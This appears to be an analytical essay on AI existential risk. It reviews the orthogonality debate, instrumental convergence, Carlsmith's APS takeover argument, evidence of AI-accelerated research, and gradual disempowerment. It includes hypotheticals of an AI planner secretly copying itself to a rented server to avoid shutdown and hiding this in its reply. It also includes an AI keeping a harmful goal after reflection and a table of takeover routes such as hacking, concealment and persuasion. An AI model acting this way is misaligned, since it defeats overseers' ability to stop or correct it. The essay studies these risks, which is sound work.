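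With a fixed list of steps, the system can do only what the list covers. Once the planner can choose the steps, the system's range grows quickly. Four programs can form 64 three-step sequences. Many would be useless, but some would achieve things no single program could, such as opening a second shop. This version still could not learn to design a shoe, but the last version could if the service were able to build a program for it. The system would then be general in Drexler's sense.

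Most of the generality comes from the planner. To plan well, it has to interpret what the owner wants, identify what each program can do, and work out what to try when a step fails. These abilities resemble those that Ngo thinks developers lack the data to train directly. The easiest way to get a good planner may be to use a large general model, in which case the owner has one general system with four specialised tools. The same difficulty applies to Goldfeder and colleagues' suggestion of composing specialists into larger systems, because whatever coordinates the specialists may have to be much less specialised than they are.

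Suppose the owner tells the system to keep the shop online, and an employee emails that he will switch off the server for the weekend. A badly designed planner might treat this as an obstacle. It could rent a second server, pay for it, copy the shop across and send the employee a friendly reply that mentions none of this. Each of the four programs would have done its normal job, with no goal beyond its current task, but the system as a whole would have resisted a shutdown. This is the unintended agent-like behaviour that worried Drexler. A planner would not necessarily act this way, but building the rest of the system from specialists does not prevent it.

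The specialists do give the owner places to intervene. The planner has to send a message whenever it needs money or a server, so the owner can record the messages, require approval for any payment above $50, or disconnect the program that rents servers. In a single large network, the same decisions might happen internally, where nobody can read them. Aguirre favours composite systems for this reason, and adds that their parts should communicate in ways people can follow, even if another format would be more efficient.

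These advantages depend on people using them. The owner may read the first twenty requests for approval carefully, but by the time there are four hundred a day, she will probably approve them all without looking. The planner can then spend the shop's money as if she had never set a limit.

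## Whether the argument for existential risk rests on a confused idea of intelligence

Researchers could still build something dangerous if they abandoned AGI as a target. But some critics reject the classic argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. They claim that the argument depends on a confusion about what "intelligence" means.

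### Two premises and two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the classic argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. *The singularity claim:* superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. *The orthogonality thesis:* any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. *Conclusion:* superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

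The orthogonality thesis comes from Nick Bostrom, who compared intelligence and goals to the two axes of a graph, with agents possible at almost any point. A brilliant machine might therefore care only about making paperclips, and turn everything, including people, into paperclips. Without this thesis, someone could accept the singularity claim and still hope that a superintelligent machine would be too wise to do anything terrible.

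Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is about *general intelligence*, the kind people have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways of reaching any given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the argument is invalid, so its conclusion could be false even if both premises are true.

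The obvious repair is to use one meaning throughout. Müller and Cannon try both and conclude that neither works.

They argue that the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful if both premises are about general intelligence. People can question their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether it was worth doing, and stop. A machine that surpassed people in every domain should be able to do the same.

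If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the problem is with the singularity claim. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go far better than any human, but it is harmless because it cannot consider anything beyond the board. In a story by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, a chess computer realises that it would win more often if it had more computing power and a secure electricity supply, and if nobody could switch it off. To realise this, the computer has to think about something other than chess. Müller and Cannon consider this ability to reframe a problem an important feature of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

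They then imagine a vastly improved Go program, AlphaGo+++. In the classic argument, this program can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but apparently not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". If it can work out that bribery and electricity are relevant to its goal, it is unclear why it would not also ask whether the goal matters.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the program could ask this question and would probably answer that winning matters most. He argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, because any mental ability, including skill at moral reasoning, can serve some goal.

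He argues that Müller and Cannon overlook the difference between considering a claim and accepting it. A more intelligent being can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to believe it. AlphaGo+++ could likewise consider the claim that killing everyone has "negative utility". But if utility, for this program, means the number of games it wins, it would conclude that the claim is false.

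Häggström also explains why a machine might examine its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, and keep it. The machine needs a standard for judging whether another goal would be better, and its current goal supplies one. A machine that has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it led to more paperclips. Switching usually would not, so the machine would keep its goal. AI researchers call this tendency *goal integrity*. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine switches to protecting ecosystems, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

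Defenders of the orthogonality thesis have often said which meaning of "intelligence" they intend. *General purpose intelligence*, one such defence, suggests that "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" would be a better term. That answers the charge of ambiguity, provided instrumental intelligence can be broad enough to make a machine dangerous.

### A system that reflects and keeps its goal

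Suppose an investment firm trains an AI system to make as much money as possible for its clients, and the system is ruining a pension fund to do so. It has read a great deal of moral philosophy and can explain better than most professors why this is wrong. When an employee asks whether profit is a worthwhile goal, the system thinks about the question at length. It concludes that changing its goal would cost the clients money, so it keeps the goal and continues to ruin the fund.

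This system can change the frame of a problem and reflect on its goals, so it has what Müller and Cannon call general intelligence, yet it keeps a harmful goal. If such a system is possible, a single meaning of "intelligence" fits both premises, and the argument is valid. Müller and Cannon take the orthogonality thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, but the thesis is only that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal. That is compatible with the agent having thought carefully about its goal. People often reflect without changing. For example, a rich man can sincerely conclude that he ought to give more to the poor and still spend the money on himself.

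Müller and Cannon anticipate part of this reply. They accept that a machine might have moral insight but no motivation to act on it, though they want defenders of the argument to justify that assumption. They add that the argument would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis. This is true, but it does little to show that humanity is safe, because an argument can do without the thesis if it has another reason to expect bad behaviour.

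The investment system would be impossible if moral facts existed independently of anyone's goals, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any agent who knew them had to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts the combination but can't rule it out, and he admits that his defence is slightly circular because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He thinks this uncertainty reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Even a machine that obeyed moral facts might not spare people. If the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, the machine might replace us with matter arranged to feel more of it.

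Evidence about people gives the critics some support. In a summary of *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) mentions Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But Dung thinks the objection that moral reasoning and intelligence depend on each other rests on a misunderstanding of what it means for intelligence and goals to be independent. Someone can be skilled at moral reasoning and use that skill for bad ends, as a con artist does when he works out how an honest man would behave.

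*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic. Intelligence evolved to help organisms survive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. This is a reason to doubt that intelligence and values are unrelated in practice, though developers train AI systems in very different conditions. It is much weaker evidence that an intelligent machine's values would be good for people, since a fox's intelligence serves values that do not include the welfare of hens.

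A better objection to Häggström's reply is that it assumes a machine with one clear final goal. People have many conflicting goals, and a trained neural network might too. Such a system could revise its goals after reflection, possibly for the worse. For example, a system trained to be both honest and helpful might decide that honesty matters less than it had thought. Developers would then find its behavior harder to predict, unless reflection reliably improves goals, which nobody has shown.

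Müller and Cannon concede that highly capable instrumental AI could do "significant damage, if designed or used badly", perhaps even cause a catastrophe, but they don't regard this as a danger from general superintelligence. They also admit that they may have made a mistake and that the risk deserves investigation.

This concession covers much of what current threat models describe. Ngo and colleagues explain how training could produce bad goals when human raters reward behaviour that only looks good, rather than inferring that an AI will have bad goals merely because any goal is possible. Researchers can test that explanation without settling whether the resulting system's intelligence is general or instrumental.

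### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech and not the Müller of Müller and Cannon, makes a broader criticism. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts the governance of digital technology. The Internet Governance Project's *did agi write this paper* (2024) announced an earlier version of the argument. Mueller attributes three fallacies to people who expect AGI to destroy humanity:

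- *Limitless generality:* a machine could have an intelligence that extends to everything.
- *Anthropomorphism:* machines will have humanlike goals and desires, including a desire to survive.
- *Omnipotence:* superior calculating ability would give a machine unlimited power.

Careful threat models do not assume limitless generality, and Ngo and colleagues explicitly rule it out. Mueller's criticism is fair when applied to looser warnings that a general system could get around any safeguard.

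The charge of anthropomorphism is more complicated, because Omohundro's influential 2008 argument for machine self-preservation came from microeconomics, as *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains. Omohundro argued that an efficient system with almost any goal would try to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A system makes no further progress towards its goal once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it has no feelings about being shut down. Ngo and colleagues rely on the same reasoning. They do assume that the system has lasting goals, and a critic can reasonably ask why it would.

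Mueller could raise that question without relying on his point about generality. A chess program is narrow but pursues a goal within its game, while a system that answers questions on every subject may have no lasting goal. Someone could therefore accept that AGI is possible and still deny that it would want to survive.

Mueller's point about omnipotence also does not depend on generality. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish capability from power, without denying that a machine could be highly capable. But a takeover requires only more power than the people trying to prevent it can muster, not unlimited power. In Ngo and colleagues' account, AI systems get much of their power from the companies and governments that deploy them. Mueller's objection is stronger against stories in which a machine goes from a single computer to control of the world by thinking alone. Anyone telling such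 a story needs to explain how the machine gets money, equipment and people's cooperation.

### What academic papers take for granted

Whether writers on AI risk make these mistakes is partly an empirical question. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) surveyed peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 233 papers, and kept 81 after removing duplicates and those that did not fit their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each one.

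They found many of the habits that Mueller criticises. Many papers compare machines with people as if the two were rivals, and a considerable share define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or a similar inner state. One paper predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Authors often switch from "AI" to "AGI" when they bring in consciousness, usually without evidence that a machine could be conscious. Bareis and colleagues write that AGI itself "remains notoriously ill-defined".

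Replacing "AGI" with a list of abilities would help with these problems. An AI does not need to be conscious to copy itself to another server, so a writer can drop the claim about consciousness.

Other criticisms in the review have nothing to do with the concept of AGI. Bareis and colleagues complain that many papers attach exact probabilities to events that nobody knows how to predict, such as one author's estimate of a 5% chance that AGI would arrive within the next few years. They think such figures make guesses look like measurements. That worry is reasonable, and using a more precise term than AGI would not make the 5% any better founded. But stating a number also makes disagreement visible, and a regulator who ignores a risk is implicitly judging its probability too.

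They also found that almost no paper discussed what AI depends on, including chips, server farms, investment and politics. In Shah's terms, this is a serious gap in the papers' development models. Anyone who predicts rapid progress should say where the electricity will come from, whatever they call the resulting system.

The review mostly uses words like "many" instead of counts to describe how common these faults are. It leaves out preprints, books and blog posts, where much of the debate takes place. It also acknowledges that the databases do not contain every scientific view. The review is good evidence that weak arguments have passed peer review, but it can't establish that the strongest arguments share their faults.

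### Does every goal lead to power?

One of the exceptions that Bareis and colleagues single out is the philosopher David Thorstad, who has questioned whether AI can keep improving at an accelerating rate. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges a different part of the case for existential risk. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that most goals give an agent reasons to seek the same things, such as survival, resources and power. Thorstad argues that writers often treat three claims as if they were one:

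| Claim | Applied to AI | Compared with people and money |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Power would help with most goals | Money would help most people get what they want |
| Goal Pursuit | Many AI agents will seek power | Most people try to earn money |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Many AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently | Most people would rob a bank if they could get away with it |

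The bottom row does not follow from the others. People who want money also care about fairness and not hurting anyone, so we cannot predict what they will do for money just from the fact that it is useful. Similarly, an AI might find power useful but not want it at humanity's expense.

None of this depends on whether AGI is possible or well defined. Thorstad directs the objection at Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which can be made without the term "AGI". Müller and Cannon's dispute with Häggström also matters little here, because an agent that never questions its final goal could still have one that includes human welfare.

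Some researchers have tried to prove that AI agents will seek power. Thorstad examines a well-known result that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They define the power an agent has in a state *s* as:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- R(s) is the reward for being in the state now.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones.
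- V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from there, with later rewards counting for less.
- E is the average over all the sets of rewards that the agent might turn out to have.
- (1 − γ)/γ keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

A state gives an agent a lot of power if the agent could do well from there whatever its goal. Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to give more power, and that keeping options open tends to be the best choice.

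A simplified case shows why this matters for shutdown. A patient agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with two places where it can stay. The three final states are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, in one of six possible orders. Switching off is best in two of those orders and entering the room is best in the other four, so most ways of assigning the rewards favour staying on.

Thorstad objects that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do without taking control of humanity. Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues give little argument for their conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

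The counting also leads to odd results. Suppose a designer replaces the "off" state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has eight states and the room still has two, the best of the ten is in Dreamland 80% of the time. Either most agents would choose Dreamland, in which case the problem is easy to fix, or a sensible agent would see that all ways of counting sheep are much alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will choose.

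Thorstad's other objection, the most damaging, is that the theorem counts possible sets of rewards, but training does not pick one at random. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her could, mathematically, have had the opposite preferences, but it doesn't follow that this person came close to becoming a robber. The no free lunch argument against general intelligence has a similar weakness, because it gives equal weight to every possible problem.

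Thorstad is less convincing on how AI systems behave. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to find a cure for cancer faster, and it said it would not, on moral grounds. This shows that the model understood the question, but not how it would act, since the investment system would also have given an excellent answer.

Defenders of instrumental convergence have since narrowed their claims. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that any goal that takes time to achieve gives an agent a reason to avoid being shut down early. It concedes that this incentive, which a stronger one could outweigh, is not a prediction of what the agent will do.

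Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to an earlier paper by Thorstad and finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. An agent that survives can usually bring about everything it could have brought about by dying, and more. But many real choices are between kinds of power that nobody can rank without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose ten outcomes are possible. One option lets the agent eliminate any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that only wants to avoid one particular outcome would choose the first option, because it rules that outcome out. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes would choose the second, because the first gives it a chance of only about 11%.

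The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney argues that most goals would give such an agent reason to seek that power, unless it expects to do very well without it or the attempt would have too great a downside. In a world of many competing powers, where seizing control is risky, instrumental convergence may be of little help in predicting what an AI will do. Mueller's point about omnipotence therefore matters more to this argument than his point about generality. If an AI is less likely to be able to overpower everyone, its developers can predict less from the usefulness of power alone and need to know more about its goals.

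## Threat models restated without AGI

Neither Thorstad nor Tarsney needs to settle what AGI is before asking whether AI systems would seek power. A writer can restate a whole threat model the same way, by replacing "AGI" with the properties the argument depends on. Some critiques of AGI then no longer apply, but others still do because they concern what machines can do or how people will use them.

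### Four steps

A restatement takes four steps:

1. Write out the argument as separate premises.
2. Delete "AGI" wherever it appears.
3. Fill each gap with the property that the premise needs, and nothing more.
4. Check whether each critique gives a reason to doubt any premise in its new wording.

One warning is that an AGI could copy itself to servers around the world, so nobody could switch it off. To do this, a system needs access to the files that store it, a way past its developer's security, and enough money or stolen passwords to use other computers. It does not need to cook, comfort a patient or learn a new trade, so the warning would still apply even if LeCun is right that nothing is general. Landgrebe and Smith's doubts about open-ended situations hardly affect it either, because most of the work involves software. But the distinction between capability and power matters a great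 deal, because a developer can decide whether the system has access to its own files or to the internet.

The new wording also exposes gaps in the argument. The warning includes no reason why the system would copy itself, or why the owners of the other servers couldn't find the copies and delete them. A reader who pictures AGI as nearly all-powerful may not notice these omissions.

A restatement fails if the term replacing "AGI" changes meaning between premises, as "AGI" itself often does. It also fails if the new term contains the conclusion. "AI powerful enough to disempower humanity" would make a takeover possible by definition and leave nothing to check in advance. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, avoids the term "transformative AI" for this reason. That term means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI that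 disempowered everyone would qualify, but the term describes the result rather than the cause.

### Takeover by APS systems

Carlsmith's replacement for AGI is the APS system, which has three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
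- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

AlphaGo makes plans, but it has no strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board. An APS system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if people tried to switch it off, and would use that prediction in its plans. Several smaller systems working together can count as one APS system.

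Carlsmith says a system can meet this standard without being AGI, superintelligent or "human-level". He also complains that people sometimes use "AGI" to mean little more than "the big AI thing".

His argument has six premises. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true. The last two columns show what happens when a reader accepts a critique of AGI.

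| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | A critique cuts feasibility to 30% | AGI is impossible, but APS systems are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feasibility:* by 2070, people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 30% | 65% |
| *Incentives:* people have strong reasons to build and deploy them | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| *Difficulty:* systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 40% | 40% |
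| *Harm:* some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| *Disempowerment:* this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| *Catastrophe:* that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 2.4%** | **about 5%** |

Carlsmith gave these figures in April 2021, when GPT-3 was his main example of a language model. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the separate premises. He also described the original numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

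Suppose someone finds the arguments that AGI cannot be built fairly convincing, thinks they apply to APS systems too, and so lowers the feasibility estimate from 65% to 30%. The total falls in proportion, to about 2.4%. That reduction is real but small beside Carlsmith's own uncertainty, and a 2.4% chance of losing control of the future is still alarming. Bringing the total below one in a thousand by changing feasibility alone would require an estimate below about 1.3%, because the other five figures multiply to about 7.9%. None of the arguments against AGI justifies that much confidence that APS systems are infeasible.

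Someone could agree with Fjelland that a machine cannot acquire the knowledge people gain by growing up among other people, and conclude that AGI is impossible because no machine will ever be a good nurse or parent. The same person could still expect machines to surpass people at research, engineering and hacking. They would then keep feasibility at 65% and the total at about 5%, because the threat argument doesn't require AGI.

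A critique might fall between these cases. If machines could never persuade people or plan a political campaign, their other skills might still qualify them as APS systems, but they would find it harder to overcome human opposition. Halving the figure for disempowerment, from 40% to 20%, would lower the total to about 2.6%.

Critiques that accept AGI can therefore reduce the risk as much as critiques that deny it. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that businesses will restrict what AI systems can do bears on harm and disempowerment. If a reader cut those figures to 40% and 20%, the total would be about 1.6%, with feasibility unchanged. Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking bear on difficulty and harm. (Learning that one premise is false can also change the others. If APS systems took decades longer to build, for example, researchers would have more time to learn how to align them.)

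Gebru and Torres's critique affects Carlsmith's probability estimates more than his premises. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on existential risk, and he acknowledges that he and the people he discusses these issues with most are "*heavily* selected for being concerned about them". He expects this to have distorted his judgement in ways that are hard to correct. A sceptic can fairly give his 5% estimate less weight for that reason, but would still need to say which premise is wrong.

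### From capabilities to power

"Advanced capability" is still broad. It becomes easier to test when each ability has a stated role in the takeover. Carlsmith discusses several ways a system might gain power and what might stop it:

| What the system does | What it could gain | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks into computers | Money, information, computing power, control of automated equipment | The cyber defences of the time, which may also use AI |
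| Hides its activities | Time before people respond | Monitoring by companies, banks and governments; factories and laboratories are hard to hide |
| Earns or steals money | Workers, equipment and computing power | Its starting position and its competitors |
| Persuades or threatens people | Labour, allies and political influence | People's resistance, and institutions that check what they are told |
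| Develops new technology | Better hardware or weapons | The need for laboratories, workers, experiments and time |
| Coordinates many copies of itself | Faster and better cooperation than human groups manage | Rival AI systems with different objectives |

No system needs to be good at all of these. A system that was bad at hacking but controlled a large company might be able to buy what it couldn't steal. Carlsmith also doesn't assume that one AI comes to rule the world. Many misaligned systems could compete with one another and still leave people with no say, much as chimpanzees have little control over their future although no single human controls the planet.

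The table shows that a capability's effect depends on the system's environment. The same hacking ability could bring enormous power in a country with weak cyber defences and almost none where other AI systems find and repair flaws first. *Defining dangerous AI* (*AI and Ethics*, 2025) argues that the usual concept of AGI ignores how an AI's abilities and strategies change when other agents are present. It proposes replacing that concept with *power-intelligence*, an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain other agents.

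The paper calls an AI dangerous only if it has high power-intelligence and its relationships with other agents might give it a reason to harm them. The relationships it considers are competition, dependence and complementarity. For example, an AI that competes with people for electricity could gain by cutting them off. An AI that depends on people to maintain its power station would lose by harming them, but if robots later took over the maintenance, people would lose that protection even though the AI itself had not changed.

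Power-intelligence is closer than AGI to what a takeover requires, and it distinguishes capability from power. But to measure it, somebody has to decide which environments are similar enough to belong in the class, just as Majumdar's definition requires somebody to choose a mix of tasks. An AI might, for example, have a lot of influence in simulated markets and very little in real ones.

Governments can discuss these risks without adopting any such measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers "general-purpose AI", meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Existing systems already fit that description, so nobody has to wait for AI to cross a threshold before assessing them. The report classes loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability, and examines what particular systems can do.

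### Runaway AI research

A common version of this threat model is that AGI will improve itself until it becomes a superintelligence that nobody can control. The argument needs a system that is good at AI research, which is a much narrower requirement than matching people at most cognitive tasks. Without "AGI", it has four premises:

1. AI systems do enough of the work of AI research to speed it up.
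2. The resulting gains speed up research further, so that progress keeps accelerating.
3. Safeguards improve more slowly than the systems they are meant to control.
4. Some of those systems are misaligned and gain power that people cannot take back.

Companies have begun to publish evidence about the first premise. OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

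The average covers tasks with very different success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents during the year, so better delegation could explain part of the improvement. If agents did only these two kinds of task, and monitoring rose from 30% to 70% of the total, overall success would rise from about 41% to 63% without any improvement in the agents.

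The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at customer prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest figure at up to $23,000. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. These figures don't measure whether the agents' work was useful. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

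Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude leads. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Claude itself provided some of the ratings.

### Has the research sped up?

AI agents can complete many research tasks without making research much faster, because the remaining work can limit the overall speed. If AI did half the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the other half, research would go twice as fast. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would go ten times as fast. The last few tasks, which may include choosing what to investigate, therefore affect the speed of research far more than their share of the work would suggest.

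METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the difference. But the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and the benchmarks consist of clearly defined tasks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

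The speedup could plausibly have come from a change in training method instead of AI assistance. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a pseudonymous blogger's continuing thread that now discusses METR's findings, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, so it may have benefited from the same training method a year later. If AI assistance had caused a further acceleration, one might expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast as they did originally, but each company seems to have sped up only once.

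A second measure shows a much larger change. In November 2026, OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The loss is the logarithm of a model's *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step. With natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown.

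A sudden improvement in OpenAI's models does not show that AI did the research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research at once, with much more computing power. That would produce a sudden improvement without help from AI. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone rules it out.

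Better prediction also does not translate directly into greater ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, shows no matching break in the trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual research.

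People also have to check what AI produces. In October 2026, the day after OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. If agents propose many more improvements to AI models, researchers may spend much of the time they save on checking those proposals.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gives another reason for caution. Most tests of automated research use narrow tasks where a computer can easily check success, but much real research has no such check. An agent monitoring a training run can recognize a failure, but an agent looking for a new training method has to judge which half-successful idea is worth another week of work. In the article's two case studies, agents could not yet do this kind of open-ended research.

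The evidence supports the claim that AI is speeding up some AI research, though it is unclear by how much. It does not show that AI can do the research alone.

### Whether the acceleration would continue

Even full automation would not necessarily cause runaway progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. A more capable model provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. The second stage could be weak because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and even a million brilliant AI researchers would have to share the same chips.

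A small difference in the strength of the loop can determine whether capability gains shrink or grow with each round. As a simplified example, suppose a ten-point gain on some capability index speeds up research enough to produce eight more points, which then produce 6.4, and so on. The gains add up to 50 points, including the first ten. If the first ten points instead produced twelve, those twelve would produce 14.4, and the gains would keep growing until something else limited them.

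Davidson thinks METR's findings make an explosion more likely but far from certain. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed while its training compute growth did not, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power. But this is weak evidence about whether a chip shortage would cap the acceleration later, perhaps at several times today's pace. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, say the whole debate depends on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and recommend experiments to improve it.

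Most critiques of AGI do little to weaken this version of the threat model. It doesn't require a system that is competent at everything, and researchers can measure automation without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. The proofs that AGI is impossible do not show that machines cannot do AI research, since there is already evidence of partial automation. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption barely applies inside an AI company. Their point that research needs computing power and real-world data does apply, because it makes continued acceleration less likely.

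The marketing critique applies most strongly here, because much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the agents. Ideally, an outside group would test agents on a fixed set of tasks and publish the results every few months. Epoch AI has made a start with a list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. The list may be incomplete, and Epoch AI asks readers to report any missing tasks.

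Such measures could also serve as triggers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, so a model could stay within a loss limit while becoming much more capable. A loss limit would still be easier to apply than "stop when you reach AGI", because two people with the same model and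 the same text can calculate the same loss.

### Passive loss of control

*Gradual disempowerment* is the usual name for a process in which people lose influence over society as AI takes over more of its work. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Writers sometimes imagine that AGI arrives first and people then hand everything over to it, but the argument works without any such system:

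1. For one task after another, AI becomes cheaper or better than people.
2. Organisations that use it outcompete those that don't, so most of them switch.
3. People lose the skills, staff and records they would need to do the work themselves.
4. Institutions that once depended on people's work or consent depend on them less, and respond less to what they want.
5. By the time people object, taking the decisions back would cost more than they can bear.

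Suppose an office pays housing benefit to 200,000 families. It buys four programs to read applications, detect fraud, calculate payments and handle appeals, none of which can do another's job. The programs work well, and over ten years the office cuts its staff from 400 to 30. Then voters elect a council that wants to judge difficult cases individually. Nobody left in the office has ever done this, and training new staff would take a year, during which thousands of families might not receive their money. The council backs down, although no program resisted it.

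A similar change could weaken people's influence on governments. A state that relies on taxing wages has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. If it got most of its revenue from companies run largely by AI, it would have less reason to do so, and a general strike would no longer threaten it much. Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy, culture and politics to reinforce one another. For instance, companies that no longer need workers might use their wealth to influence laws.

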